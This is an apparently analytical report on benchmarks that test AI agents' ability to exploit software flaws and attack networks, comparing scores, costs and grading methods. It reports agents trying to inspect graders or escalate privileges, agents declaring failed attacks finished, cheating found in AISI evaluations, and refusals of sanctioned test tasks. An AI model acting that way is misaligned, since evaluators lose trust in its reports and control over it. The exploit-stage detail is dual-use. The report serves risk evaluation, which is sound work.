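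Scores level off quickly as the number of attempts grows. If Kimi-K2.5 had the same 26.1% chance on every one-day task, 16 attempts would bring it to about 99%, but it reached only 37.5%. It evidently exploits some flaws fairly reliably and others never. Running the same agent more often won't change that, but changing the scaffold can. Fan and colleagues built a system that analyzes its failed attempts and rewrites its prompts, tools and instructions before trying again. With up to 16 attempts in total, this raised Kimi-K2.5's score from 37.5% to 45% on the one-day tasks and from 20% to 37.5% on the zero-day tasks. Qwen3-235B scored 32.5% on both sets of tasks, so having the description no longer gave it an advantage.

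None of these was the strongest model of its time. Fan and colleagues also cite a score of 90% for OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, but that score is from version 1.0 and covers only 34 of the 40 tasks. If the model had failed the other six, it would have scored about 77%. Version 1.0 still had the grading faults, so part of the 90% may be credit for attacks that did not work. Even after generous deductions for both problems, the score would be well above any in the table. A test on which one model scores 90% also leaves little room to measure improvement in the next.

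### Agents that also build the target

Preparing the 40 tasks in CVE-Bench took 5 to 24 person-hours per flaw, or between 200 and 960 hours in total. Researchers who want to test agents on hundreds of flaws have to automate the preparation too. *From CVE Entries to Verifiable Exploits* (2025) presents CVE-GENIE, a team of AI agents that tries to turn CVE entries into exploits whose effect a program can verify. Its developers ran it on 841 CVEs.

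A successful reproduction typically cost about $2 and took 18 minutes. Failures cost up to $4 and took up to 35 minutes on average. Because the failures also cost money, the price of each working exploit depends on the success rate. If s is the share of CVEs that the system reproduces, each success costs at most about

2 + 4(1 − s)/s dollars.

That comes to $6 if half of the attempts succeed and $18 if a fifth do. Either would be cheap compared with a day of an expert's time. But the 18 minutes cover only the successful attempts, which probably involved more of the easy flaws.

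The developers limited the agent to $5 and 45 minutes per CVE. Before they set this limit, its most expensive success had cost $6, so the limit would have made that attempt a failure. A criminal group that wanted an exploit for one particular product would have little reason to stop at $5.

Many failures of such a system may have nothing to do with exploitation. When Fang and colleagues tried to reproduce published flaws themselves, they gave up on many because the records did not specify which other software the program needed, the ready-made containers were broken, or the descriptions were too vague. An automated pipeline will face the same problems. Only the vague descriptions would hinder an attack on a real Larkpost server, since the law firm has already installed the program and the software it needs. A low success rate in reproducing CVEs from scratch can therefore make agents look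 less dangerous than they are.

*ReproBench* (2026) divides the work into six phases, worth up to 100 points in total, to locate such failures. It covers 30 CVEs from 14 vendors and 450 runs. A language model inspects the files the agent leaves behind and gives credit only where it can cite concrete evidence, with partial credit for incomplete or weakly supported steps. Since the phases are scored separately, an agent can presumably earn points for preparation without triggering the flaw. A score of 60 would then measure progress rather than a 60% chance of a working exploit.

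### From a patch to a crash

With open-source software, an agent can often start from the patch itself. Lee and Brumley summarise the Patch-to-PoC study, in which language models caused crashes for 56% of the Linux kernel bugs tested, with another language model judging whether each attempt had succeeded. Lee and Brumley's summaries of other work are not fully reliable, though. They describe CVE-Bench as relying on tools for detecting memory errors, but its agents attack running web applications and its graders check the eight goals.

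Even if the 56% figure is accurate, it measures proofs of concept, not working exploits. In *ExploitBench*, publicly available models regularly crashed the browser engine but almost never got it to run their own code. An agent could therefore probably write working exploits for well below 56% of kernel flaws.

A crash has the advantage that a program can verify it. Lee and Brumley run the agent's input on both the old and the patched version and accept it as a crash only if the old version crashes and the patched one exits normally. Brumley and colleagues set a similar condition for exploits derived from patches. Without the run on the patched version, an agent could get credit for triggering an unrelated bug that the patch did not fix.

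### Separating the search from the attack

Comparing the one-day and zero-day versions of CVE-Bench shows how much a description helps, but an agent that fails a zero-day task may have missed the flaw or found it and been unable to exploit it. *AgentXploit* (Liang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) introduces AgentXploit-Bench, which distinguishes these two failures. The benchmark contains 72 publicly known flaws from 12 open-source projects for building or running AI agents. The paper's own system uses one agent to search the source code and another to carry out the attack, both running on OpenAI's gpt-5.1-codex.

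| Mode | What the system gets | What it has to do | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analysis only | The source code | Trace how an attacker's input reaches a dangerous operation | 71.8% |
| Exploit only | A description of the flaw, the goal and a running copy | Carry out the attack | 88.0% |
| End to end | The source code and a running copy | Both | 59.3% |

The exploit-only mode is the only one that resembles a test starting from a public notice, but it gives the system more information than most notices do because it also identifies the dangerous operation. If the two steps were independent, the success rate for the whole task would be the product of their separate rates, about 63%, which is close to the actual 59.3%. In the first of three runs, the system failed on 29 flaws. It did not find the right path through the code for 20 of them, and for the other nine it found the path but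 could not complete the attack.

Finding a flaw was still harder than exploiting it, as Fang and colleagues had concluded for GPT-4, but the gap was much smaller. The success rate of Liang and colleagues' system fell by about 29 percentage points when it had to find the flaw itself, compared with 80 for GPT-4. The comparison is rough because the flaws were different and the newer system could read the source code. Results also varied widely between projects. In the first run, the system succeeded on 19 of the 22 flaws in the GPT_Academic project, but on only 24 of the other 50.

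Because all 72 flaws were public, the model might have seen some of them in training. Liang and colleagues checked this on 20 tasks by renaming functions and variables, deleting comments and moving the relevant files. The share of flaws the system found fell only from 71.7% to 68.3%, so it was not relying much on familiar names. They left the structure of the code unchanged, however, and the model could still have recognised that.

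The researchers also ran Codex, OpenAI's general coding agent, with the same underlying model. It succeeded in 38.4% of its end-to-end runs. In 92 of 216 runs it declared the job finished when the attack had not worked, and in 88 of those it still had budget left. When the researchers told it to keep going and gave it as large a budget as their own system, its success rate rose to 46.3%, so some of its failures came from stopping too soon.

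Extra information does not always help an agent. In *Beyond End-to-End Success*, Shao, Fang and colleagues (2026) gave agents artificial security tasks in which they had to find a piece of information and use it several steps later. Gemini 2.5 Flash often failed, mostly because it never found the information. When given a hint about how to tell two kinds of network service apart, it found the information in 95.4% of runs, compared with 65.5% when given an equally long message without the hint. The newer Gemini 3.7 Flash found the information less often with the same hint. Evaluators may therefore have to measure how much a CVE description helps each new model.

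## Testing whether an AI agent can finish an exploit against well-defended software

Crashing Larkpost doesn't let an agent read a client's documents. Going from a crash to full control takes skills that people usually need years to learn, according to Bugcrowd, a company that runs reward programmes for people who report flaws. It says that a new working exploit for V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser, is worth at least $10,000 in bounties even if the flaw is already public. In May 2026, two groups of researchers published *ExploitGym* and *ExploitBench*, which test whether AI agents can do this work. Claude Mythos Preview exploited 21% of the V8 flaws in *ExploitGym* and 44% of those in *ExploitBench*, even though only *ExploitBench* left V8's defences on.

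### From a crash to running code

Larkpost crashes because the long file name overwrites memory that the program needs for something else. At this point the attacker can cause damage but can't control what kind. The attacker usually first gains limited memory access, the ability to read or change a small part of the program's memory in a predictable way. The next step is wider memory access, the ability to read or change memory at almost any chosen address. Reading memory matters as much as changing it, because ASLR protects a program only while its addresses stay secret. With wider access, the attacker can change the data that determine which instruction the processor executes next, and so gain control of execution. The exploit is complete when the program carries out instructions the attacker chose.

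Stack canaries, ASLR and other defences make these stages harder. V8 has its own defence, the heap sandbox, which isolates the memory that holds a web page's JavaScript objects. An attacker with limited access inside that memory has to find a separate way out before going further.

Wang and colleagues describe a run in which GPT-5.4 completed all the stages. It started with a five-line input that crashed a debugging version of V8 but caused only a harmless error message in the normal version. The agent worked out what triggered the flaw and used it to read slightly beyond the end of an object. It extended this to reading memory throughout the program, then took control of execution and ran a command. The flaw became public after GPT-5.4's training data ended, so the model had not memorised an exploit for it. When the researchers switched V8's defences back on, GPT-5.4 could no longer run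 code.

A flaw can also be exploitable without causing a crash. V8 contains a compiler that turns frequently used JavaScript into machine code while the page is running. Lee and Brumley found that flaws in this compiler rarely crash the engine, because they make the compiler produce wrong code rather than access forbidden memory. A test that measures only crashes can therefore overrate some flaws and miss others.

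### How ExploitGym works

*ExploitGym* contains 898 tasks, each built from a real flaw that has since received a patch.

| Software | Tasks | Main sources of flaws | Defences the evaluator can switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary programs ("userspace"), such as FFmpeg and OpenSSL | 520 | OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that bombards open-source programs with generated inputs | ASLR, stack canaries |
| V8 | 185 | Automated and human reports to Chrome's developers | ASLR, heap sandbox |
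| Linux kernel | 193 | A Google exploit contest and an automated bug finder | Kernel ASLR, limits on a feature that exposes more of the kernel to ordinary processes |

The agent gets the source code, the compiled program, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it. The evaluator can also supply the patch, but Wang and colleagues withheld it in their main experiments. The agent attacks a copy of the program on a separate machine, which it can reset at any time. It has two hours and one attempt. An internet filter lets it download standard software packages and little else.

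The target machine holds a secret value, or flag, which changes with every run. To read it, the agent must execute code with privileges it should not have. An AI judge then reviews the record of the run to check that the agent used the assigned flaw and did not copy a public exploit. The attempt counts as a success only if the agent submits the right flag and the judge approves.

The table gives the number of successes for each model. The last column comes from a second round, in which the researchers switched the defences on and gave each model only the tasks it had already solved.

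| Model | Userspace (of 520) | V8 (of 185) | Kernel (of 193) | Total, defences off | Total, defences on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 107 | 38 | 12 | 157 (17.5%) | 45 |
| GPT-5.5 | 71 | 27 | 22 | 120 (13.4%) | 21 |
| GPT-5.4 | 38 | 15 | 1 | 54 (6.0%) | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 | 2 | 1 | 15 (1.7%) | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10 | 2 | 0 | 12 (1.3%) | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | 3 | 0 | 7 (0.8%) | 0 |
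| GLM-5.1 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 (0.4%) | 0 |

### Reading the results with defences off

Nobody knows the highest possible score, because some of the 898 flaws may be impossible to exploit. Wang and colleagues did not write an exploit for every flaw, as CVE-Bench's developers did for their set, because exploits of this kind are so hard to write. If only half the flaws were exploitable, Mythos Preview's 157 successes would be 35% of the exploitable ones.

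The share of flaws exploited doesn't support Wang and colleagues' description of V8 as "substantially harder" than userspace programs, although the counts suggest it. Mythos Preview exploited 20.6% of the userspace flaws and 20.5% of the V8 flaws, while GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 both did slightly better on V8. Kernel flaws distinguish the models, since only Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 exploited more than one. The kernel's memory is harder to predict because every process on the machine shares it, and many kernel flaws depend on timing that an attacker can't fully control. A failed attempt often crashes the whole machine and leaves few clues about what went wrong.

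Some models failed because they stopped early. Claude Opus 4.7 had fewer than half as many successes as the older Opus 4.6. It averaged 14 minutes and $3.40 per task, compared with 67 minutes and $21.76 for Opus 4.6, and often concluded that the flaw was not exploitable. GPT-5.4 refused 36 tasks on safety grounds, even though the researchers had arranged for the developers to switch off their filters. With OpenAI's normal filters on, GPT-5.5 made no progress towards an exploit on any task, and in 88.2% of cases the filters blocked it before it ran a command.

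The comparison between the top two models is not quite even. Anthropic staff report in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) that all models received identical prompts. But according to Wang and colleagues, Mythos Preview had a file of instructions that the others did not get. Anthropic ran the Mythos Preview trials itself. It is unclear how much the file helped.

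The two models also differed in which flaws they exploited. Both exploited 91 of the same flaws, while Mythos Preview exploited 66 that GPT-5.5 did not, and GPT-5.5 exploited 29 that Mythos Preview did not. Weaker models exploited four others, bringing the total for the two-hour runs to 190. An attacker with access to several models could therefore exploit more flaws than the best single model in the table.

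GPT-5.5 cost about $35 per task, counting failures, or roughly $31,000 for the whole set. That works out to $259 per working exploit, compared with about $1,300 for Opus 4.6. A single attempt cost more with GPT-5.5, so its lower cost per exploit comes entirely from its higher success rate.

### Giving the agent more time

After two hours, GPT-5.5 was still working on 36% of the tasks and Mythos Preview on 24%. The researchers then gave Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 six hours per task. Opus 4.6 had about 15 successes in the first half hour and almost none after that, while Mythos Preview kept finding new exploits through the end of the six hours. The longer runs raised the number of flaws exploited by at least one model from 190 to 239.

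Part of that increase may be luck, since a second attempt can succeed where the first failed even if it takes no longer. But the difference between the two models is hard to explain by luck. A time limit that suits one model can be too short for its successor. An evaluator who tested only Opus 4.6 would have concluded that thirty minutes was enough, and would then have badly underestimated Mythos Preview.

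### What the defences stopped

With the defences on, Mythos Preview repeated 45 of its 157 successes and GPT-5.5 repeated 21 of its 120. The four weakest models repeated none. Mythos Preview's successes fell from 107 to 25 in userspace and from 12 to 3 in the kernel, but it kept 17 of its 38 V8 exploits. GPT-5.5 did better in the kernel, where it kept 8 of 22, than on V8, where it kept 3 of 27. The defences are therefore still worth having, but how well they work depends on both the software and the model.

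Wang and colleagues report that agents still succeeded on 37 userspace, 20 V8 and 12 kernel tasks. These totals combine the results of all the models, so a flaw that two models exploited counts twice.

The defences may also look more effective than they were, because an agent that succeeds once may fail on a second attempt under the same conditions. If, for example, Mythos Preview would repeat only 80% of its successes with the defences still off, chance alone would have cut its total from 157 to about 126, and the defences would account only for the fall from 126 to 45. The researchers also retried only the flaws that a model had exploited in the first round, so the defences-on totals leave out any others that it would have exploited on a second attempt.

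The agents got past V8's sandbox with published escape methods. Against ASLR, they sometimes changed only part of an address or tried several values until one worked. Guessing is easier when the agent can reset the target after every crash, which an attacker can't do to a live Larkpost server. *ExploitGym* does not penalise failed guesses, so its results can't show whether an analyst may still answer "no" to Automatable because mitigations make exploitation unreliable.

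### The AI judge

The judge rejected many captured flags because the agent had used a flaw other than the assigned one. This happened in 69 of Mythos Preview's 226 captures and 90 of GPT-5.5's 210. Usually the agent had found a more useful flaw near the assigned one while studying the code. In a few cases it decided that the assigned flaw was unexploitable and searched for another, either by reading the source code or by running the program on many generated inputs.

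To assess the danger of one particular flaw, a reader needs the number of successes, where Mythos Preview leads by 157 to 120. The number of flags probably matters more for assessing the agent, since a break-in harms the victim whichever flaw the agent used. The two models are close on flags, which they captured in 25% and 23% of all tasks.

To check the judges, two researchers examined 59 runs by hand and excluded one that they could not decide. A judge running on GPT-5.5 agreed with them on all 58 remaining runs, and one running on Claude Opus 4.6 agreed on 56. In both of its mistakes, the Claude judge accepted an exploit of an unrelated flaw. For most models, both judges scored every captured flag. They disagreed on 19 of the 313 flags, and people settled those cases.

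Only the Claude judge assessed the Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 runs. In the hand-checked sample, it accepted 2 of the 28 exploits it should have rejected. If it erred at the same rate on Mythos Preview's runs, it should have rejected about 5 of the 157 successes. Because the sample is small, the true error rate could be as high as about 24%, but even then Mythos Preview would have about 136 successes, still more than GPT-5.5.

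### How ExploitBench works

Lee and Brumley tested how far an agent gets before it fails. Their test covers only 41 vulnerabilities, all in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. Every run configures V8 as it would be for Chrome users, with ASLR, stack canaries and the heap sandbox on. The agent receives the patch, a short description, and the vulnerable and patched versions of the program, but no ready-made input that causes a crash.

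The test groups 16 capabilities, also called flags, into five tiers, and an agent earns each flag separately. The table shows on how many of the 41 flaws each model reached each stage in at least one of three runs. Tier 1 has two rows because it contains two capabilities.

| Tier | What the agent has to do | Capabilities | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 in Codex |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Reach the faulty code | 2 | 41 | 41 | 41 |
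| 4 | Trigger the flaw | 3 | 37 | 27 | 31 |
| 3 | Gain limited memory access inside the sandbox | 4 | 35 | 13 | 20 |
| 2 | Gain wider access or learn secret addresses outside it | 5 | 21 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | Control execution | 1 | 18 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | Run its own code | 1 | 18 | 0 | 1 |

Programs do all the grading. To test memory access, the grader puts a random number in memory and checks whether the agent's exploit can read it. To test control of execution, it picks a random address and checks whether the exploit makes the processor jump there. To test code execution, it checks whether the exploit can make V8 perform an action that ordinary JavaScript cannot, using another random value. The grader repeats the test three times with memory arranged differently, and the agent gets credit only if the exploit works every time.

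Because of this randomness, the common shortcut of using a fixed memory address did not work. The researchers audited 615 runs and found 429 submissions that contained a fixed address, and none earned credit for it. They also recorded 19 cases in which an agent tried to inspect the grader or gain more privileges on the test machine, all without success. The audit probably left out Mythos Preview, since five of the nine models came from companies other than Anthropic, and running five models three times on each of 41 flaws would produce exactly 615 runs.

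### Turns, reminders and vendors' own scaffolds

Each run lasts up to 300 turns. A turn is one round of thinking followed by one use of a tool. Lee and Brumley set the limit in turns instead of hours because some companies' models respond much faster than others, and a time limit would favour the faster ones.

The tests ran each model in up to three setups. The main one uses the same simple scaffold for every model. The second adds automatic reminders, for instance when an agent stops early or has not submitted anything for 50 turns. The third, used only with GPT-5.5, replaces the scaffold with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

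Reminders raised the number of flaws on which GPT-5.5 reached tier 3 from 13 to 22. They lowered the number for Gemini 3.1 Pro from 16 to 8, though that model also had about three times as many connection failures in the runs with reminders. Mythos Preview ran code on 16 flaws with reminders and 18 without. Cheng and colleagues report that it exploited 21 different flaws across the two arrangements, so it exploited only 13 in both, and the flaws it exploits evidently vary from run to run.

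Codex let GPT-5.5 exploit one flaw to run its own code, which no other publicly available model did in any setup. Codex also cut the average cost of a run from $51 to $10. A later leaderboard from Lee and Brumley adds a second flaw that GPT-5.5 exploited in Codex with reminders.

Four of the eight publicly available models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, gained limited memory access on some flaws but almost never escaped the sandbox. The other four, including GLM-5.1, could trigger some flaws but rarely gained even that access. Lee and Brumley argue that all eight lacked the necessary reasoning, since their failed runs did not cluster at the 300-turn limit. But runs would also end before the limit if agents gave up early, and GPT-5.5's improvement with reminders at tier 3 shows that some did. The argument has better support at tier 2, where the reminders made no such difference.

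Mythos Preview sometimes used methods that the researchers had thought impractical. The public exploits for CVE-2023-6702 worked only some of the time, which is a problem for attackers because they may get only one try. Cheng and colleagues quote Lee as saying that he and one exploit's author had discussed a more reliable method but dismissed it as too complex. Mythos Preview carried out that method.

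The researchers estimate that each Mythos Preview run cost about $204. Three runs on each of the 41 flaws would cost about $25,000, or roughly $1,400 for each of the 18 flaws the model exploited. That is well below the $10,000 bounty, but Google pays the bounty only for the first working exploit against a version in current use.

It is unclear who carried out these measurements. Lee and Brumley write that Anthropic supplied model credits but was not involved in the measurements. According to Cheng and colleagues, Anthropic ran all the Claude models and sent the results and transcripts to the researchers, who verified them.

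### One model and two scores on V8

Mythos Preview exploited 38 of 185 V8 flaws (21%) in *ExploitGym* with the defences off and 18 of 41 (44%) in *ExploitBench* with them on. With the defences also on in *ExploitGym*, its result there falls to 17 of 185 (9%), which widens the gap. Chance is unlikely to explain even the smaller gap, because the 95% confidence intervals for the 21% and 44% scores are about 15% to 27% and 30% to 59%, and do not overlap.

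| | ExploitGym | ExploitBench |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview's result on V8 | 38 of 185 (21%) | 18 of 41 (44%) |
| V8's defences | Off | On |
| Choice of flaws | Any reported flaw with a working trigger | Flaws from a list called the V8 Exploit Tracker |
| Starting information | Description and triggering input | Description and patch |
| Feedback | The flag, once the exploit works | A grade for each capability at any time |
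| Budget | One attempt of two hours | Three attempts of 300 turns |
| Check | Flag and AI judge | Automatic, in three randomised rounds |

The choice of flaws probably matters most. Many of the V8 flaws in *ExploitGym* came from an automated bug finder, and agents did worse on these than on flaws that people had reported. Some of the machine-found flaws may give an attacker only a crash. The flaws in *ExploitBench* come from a list about exploits, and Lee and Brumley say that public write-ups exist for them. If Mythos Preview could exploit 44% of exploitable V8 flaws under either set of rules, its 21% success rate in *ExploitGym* would mean that about 47% of the V8 flaws there are exploitable. This is an illustration, not an estimate, but it shows that the choice of flaws alone could explain the gap.

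A patch also gives an agent more information than a triggering input does. It points to the faulty lines, and V8's developers often include a test with it that triggers the flaw. Wang and colleagues took many of their triggering inputs from such tests. An agent in *ExploitBench* therefore often has both the patch and a triggering input, while one in *ExploitGym* has only the input.

Mythos Preview also had more attempts in *ExploitBench*. It exploited 18 flaws there, typically succeeding in two of the three runs on each. With a single attempt per flaw, it would have exploited about 12, or 29%. This estimate is rough because it uses the median success rate as if it were the average, but it suggests that the extra attempts account for about two thirds of the gap between 44% and 21%.

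The two-hour limit in *ExploitGym* would have reduced the score further. In the *ExploitBench* runs where Mythos Preview got past the sandbox, it took an average of two hours and five minutes to gain its first capability outside. At that pace, it would often have run out of time in *ExploitGym* before running any code. The number of turns explains less, because Mythos Preview averaged 289 calls to the model per task in *ExploitGym*, close to the 300-turn limit in *ExploitBench*.

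Two differences, however, made *ExploitBench* harder, and without them its score would presumably have been even higher. It left the defences on, and its check for running code is stricter. *ExploitGym* accepts any exploit that gets V8 to launch the program that reads the flag, while *ExploitBench* requires the attacker's own instructions to run inside V8's main thread, three times out of three.

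The 21% and 44% figures therefore don't give the chance that Mythos Preview can exploit the next V8 flaw. An attacker would choose which flaws to work on, wait for the patch, and try as often as the budget allowed, conditions closer to those in *ExploitBench*. An analyst who wants to know what share of all new V8 flaws an agent could exploit needs a set that includes unpromising ones, as *ExploitGym* does. Running the same flaws under both sets of rules would separate the causes of the difference between the two figures, but no such experiment seems to have been published.

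### An exact check and a flexible one

Lee and Brumley object to AI judges because two judges can disagree about the same run, whereas their own grader always gives a submission the same result for the same random values. That is an advantage for measuring how far an agent got. An agent can easily claim wide memory access in its notes without having it, and the grader uses the hidden number to check the claim.

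An exact check can still measure the wrong thing, as CVE-Bench's faulty graders did. Lee and Brumley's grader tests what an exploit can do, not which flaw it uses, though they say their checks are aligned with the assigned flaw by design. This is true of the check for triggering the flaw, because the grader also runs the input on the patched version. The checks for memory access and running code seem to use only the vulnerable version, so an exploit for another flaw in the same old copy of V8 could presumably pass. An AI judge that reads the whole run could catch this but would sometimes make mistakes, so the two methods would work better together than either does alone.

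### Results for later models

In May 2026 Cheng and colleagues predicted that models at Mythos Preview's level would become widely available within 6 to 12 months. Five weeks later, OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) described a model that was competitive with Mythos Preview on *ExploitBench* while producing about a third as much text. At first only a small group of partners could use it, but OpenAI planned a general release within weeks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports the scores of Sol's successor, GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI tested without the safeguards that ordinary users face.

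| Model | ExploitBench score | ExploitGym success rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 78.5% | 30.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 100% | 42.4% |

On the public leaderboard, an *ExploitBench* percentage is the average share of the 16 capabilities that an agent demonstrates, as Epoch AI explains, rather than the share of flaws it exploits. Fourteen of the capabilities come before control of execution, so an agent that demonstrated all 14 on every flaw would score 87.5% without ever running its own code. Mythos Preview, which exploited 18 of the 41 flaws, has a leaderboard score of 68%.

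OpenAI also calculates its score differently from the leaderboard. According to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, OpenAI combines the capabilities from five attempts at each flaw instead of averaging them. A perfect score should still mean that Astra ran code by exploiting each of the 41 flaws, though for some it may have succeeded in only one of the five attempts.

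Some of these old flaws may also have been in Astra's training data. Socket reports that in one task Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw and recalled a different known one. To reduce this problem, OpenAI built the internal test of recent flaws mentioned earlier. Penligent, a security vendor, says the test contained 20 V8 flaws published after Astra's training data ended, and that Astra used far more of them to run code than GPT-5.6 Sol did. This suggests memorization does not explain most of the improvement, although only OpenAI has run the test.

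Neowin's *OpenAI's new GPT-5.5-Cyber tops Claude Mythos 5 in vulnerability benchmark* reports *ExploitGym* scores of 39.5% for GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version for security work, and 25.95% for GPT-5.5. These scores are hard to compare with the original results, in which Wang and colleagues measured 13.4% for GPT-5.5. Counting every captured flag would raise that figure to 23.4%, and a longer time limit could raise it further, but it is unclear which changes OpenAI made.

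At least one difference is known for GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI ran on an internal service that responds faster than the public one, with limits of two and six hours. OpenAI later converted the run times to the public service's expected speed, which put some runs over the limit. A model can do more in two hours on a faster service, and Lee and Brumley counted turns to avoid this distortion.

Scores for Anthropic's later models have similar problems. LLM Stats lists Claude Fable 5 at 78% on *ExploitBench*, while OpenAI's comparison, as reproduced by Vellum, lists its successor, Fable 5.1, at 70%. Different safeguards or test conditions are at least as likely to explain the drop as a decline in the model's ability to write exploits. Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra* warns that some of the Claude scores in that comparison, including those for *ExploitGym*, do not come from the public version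 of Fable 5.1.

Even an agent with a perfect score on V8 would not gain control of a user's computer, because running code inside V8 gives control of only one browser tab, and Chrome confines each tab in another sandbox. When OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 Sol on the full Chromium and Firefox browsers, it found flaws and built parts of exploits but never completed a working attack by itself. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026), an outside evaluation, found that Astra could consistently find and exploit serious flaws in a range of targets, but not in fully hardened ones.

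## Testing a whole attack across a network

After reconnaissance and delivery, a reliable exploit for Larkpost gets an attacker into only one server. The firm's emails, backups and staff accounts are mostly on other machines, and the attacker needs passwords or further flaws to reach them. Moving from one machine to the next is called lateral movement. Most machines the attacker comes across are of no use, so much of the skill is in choosing what to try.

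The tests described so far mostly leave out this work, because the evaluator supplies the target and usually the flaw. To include it, evaluators use a cyber range, a simulated network in which the agent must find its own way from a starting point to a goal.

An agent that is good at every step can still fail at the whole attack, because the success rates of independent steps multiply. With 32 steps at 96% each, the chance of completing them all is about 27%. Raising each step to 98% nearly doubles that chance, to about 52%. The real chance is higher if the agent can retry a failed step or take another route, and lower if one mistake makes later steps more likely to fail. The latter seems to be common. According to Irregular's *CyScenarioBench*, which introduces the company's own set of multi-stage tests, models often do well on single tasks but fail to put them in sequence or recover from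 errors they caused.

### The Last Ones

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a range called The Last Ones, which simulates a company network of about 20 machines in four segments. The attack has 32 steps and ends with control of the whole network. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. An agent can use up to 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) per attempt.

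In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the range, in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps per attempt, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. The three completed attempts account for 96 of Mythos Preview's roughly 220 steps. The other seven averaged about 18, so most of its lead over Opus 4.6 came from the three completions.

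Mythos Preview could not complete AISI's second range, Cooling Tower, which tests attacks on industrial equipment. The model got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so the failure is weak evidence about its ability to attack the equipment itself.

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that, a month later, a newer version of the same model had completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10.

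Ten attempts are too few to show a real difference between these scores. The 95% confidence interval is about 11% to 60% for 3 completions in 10 and about 31% to 83% for 6 in 10. The Cooling Tower result is better evidence that the newer checkpoint had improved, since no model had completed that range before. If it did improve, a range result applies only to the exact version AISI tested, and the developer may release a different one.

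In July, AISI tested two open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's safeguards. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that GLM-5.2 got as far on The Last Ones as Claude Opus 4.5, which is less than seven months older. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI notes that the step count alone can't show whether a model lacks the skill for the next step or has lost track of what it was doing in a long task. Shao and colleagues address this problem in their artificial tasks by recording whether each run ever reached the step they wanted to test. On a range, evaluators could also start some runs just past the step where the model stalled.

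A full-length run cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with another open-weight model, DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek V4-Pro was the weakest of the three, but at that price an attacker could afford failed attacks on many companies.

### Alerts that cost nothing

AISI's ranges begin after the attacker has gained access to the network, so they don't test the break-in from outside, which is what the Automatable question is about. The agent still has to do similar work inside the network.

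The ranges also have no active defenders or defensive software, and an agent is not penalized for actions that would set off a security alert. In a real law firm, somebody might disconnect the Larkpost server after the first burst of failed logins, but in The Last Ones the agent can keep guessing. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks it already had access to, and said it could not be sure about well-defended ones. It plans ranges with monitoring and live incident response. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* also calls for tests with active defenders, partly because models may soon complete every range that lacks them.

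Real operations can also take much longer than AISI's 20 hours. Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE+* says an expert may need weeks or months of guided effort to complete one.

Mythos Preview was still making progress when it reached the limit of 100 million tokens, so a larger budget would probably have produced more completions. However, AISI reported in July that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, and it is unclear how much this affected the range results.

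### Adding one difficulty at a time

The Last Ones combines so many difficulties that a failure could have many causes. *PACEbench* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) introduced the difficulties separately, in four types of task. The last column gives the scores of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best of the seven models tested, with up to five attempts per task.

| Type of task | What the agent faces | Tasks | Score |
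|---|---|---|---|
| Single | One vulnerable machine | 17 | 0.412 |
| Blended | Several machines, an unknown number of them vulnerable | 7 | 0.263 |
| Chained | Machines that it can reach only through other machines | 5 | 0.267 |
| Defended | A vulnerable machine behind a firewall that filters web requests | 3 | 0 |

The overall score weights the four types:

0.2 × single + 0.3 × blended + 0.3 × chained + 0.2 × defended.

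For Claude 3.7 Sonnet this gives a total of 0.241. One of the published numbers for GPT-5-mini must be wrong. The paper ranks it second with a total of 0.185, but also lists a chained score of 0.316, which would make its total 0.244, the highest of all.

The task was much harder when agents had several machines to choose from. Several models could exploit CVE-2023-50564 on a single machine, but none could do so in a larger network. Liu, Huang and colleagues attribute this to the network's non-vulnerable machines. However, they label the task as one in which every machine is vulnerable, so other vulnerable machines may have distracted the models instead. In the chained tasks, agents often broke into the first machine but got no further.

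No model got past a firewall. The test was demanding because all three firewalls were the latest versions, with no publicly known weaknesses, so the agent had to discover a new way through. Many companies' firewalls are presumably in a worse state. The researchers concluded that models did not yet pose a general threat, which may have been fair in 2025. But they did not test Mythos Preview or any model close to it, and a better scaffold alone raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's total by 65%.

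### AgentCyberRange

*AgentCyberRange* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026), a newer test from Fudan University, combines the difficulties again and is open for others to use. It splits the attack into two parts. In the web part, the agent gets the address of a web application and has to find and exploit as many flaws as it can. The 15 real applications contain 110 flaws, including 18 that were zero-days when the researchers found them and 36 that the researchers planted.

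In the network part, the agent gets only an entry point to one of eight company networks. It has to break in and take over more machines within two hours and 500 steps. The networks contain 156 machines, but 113 are decoys that are not on any attack path. Some networks have antivirus software or honeypots, which are fake services meant to expose intruders. In a few, another AI agent defends the network by reacting to noisy scans and repeated failed logins.

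The table gives each model's average over three runs and, in brackets, the share it achieved in at least one of the three.

| Model | Scaffold | Web flaws | Network targets |
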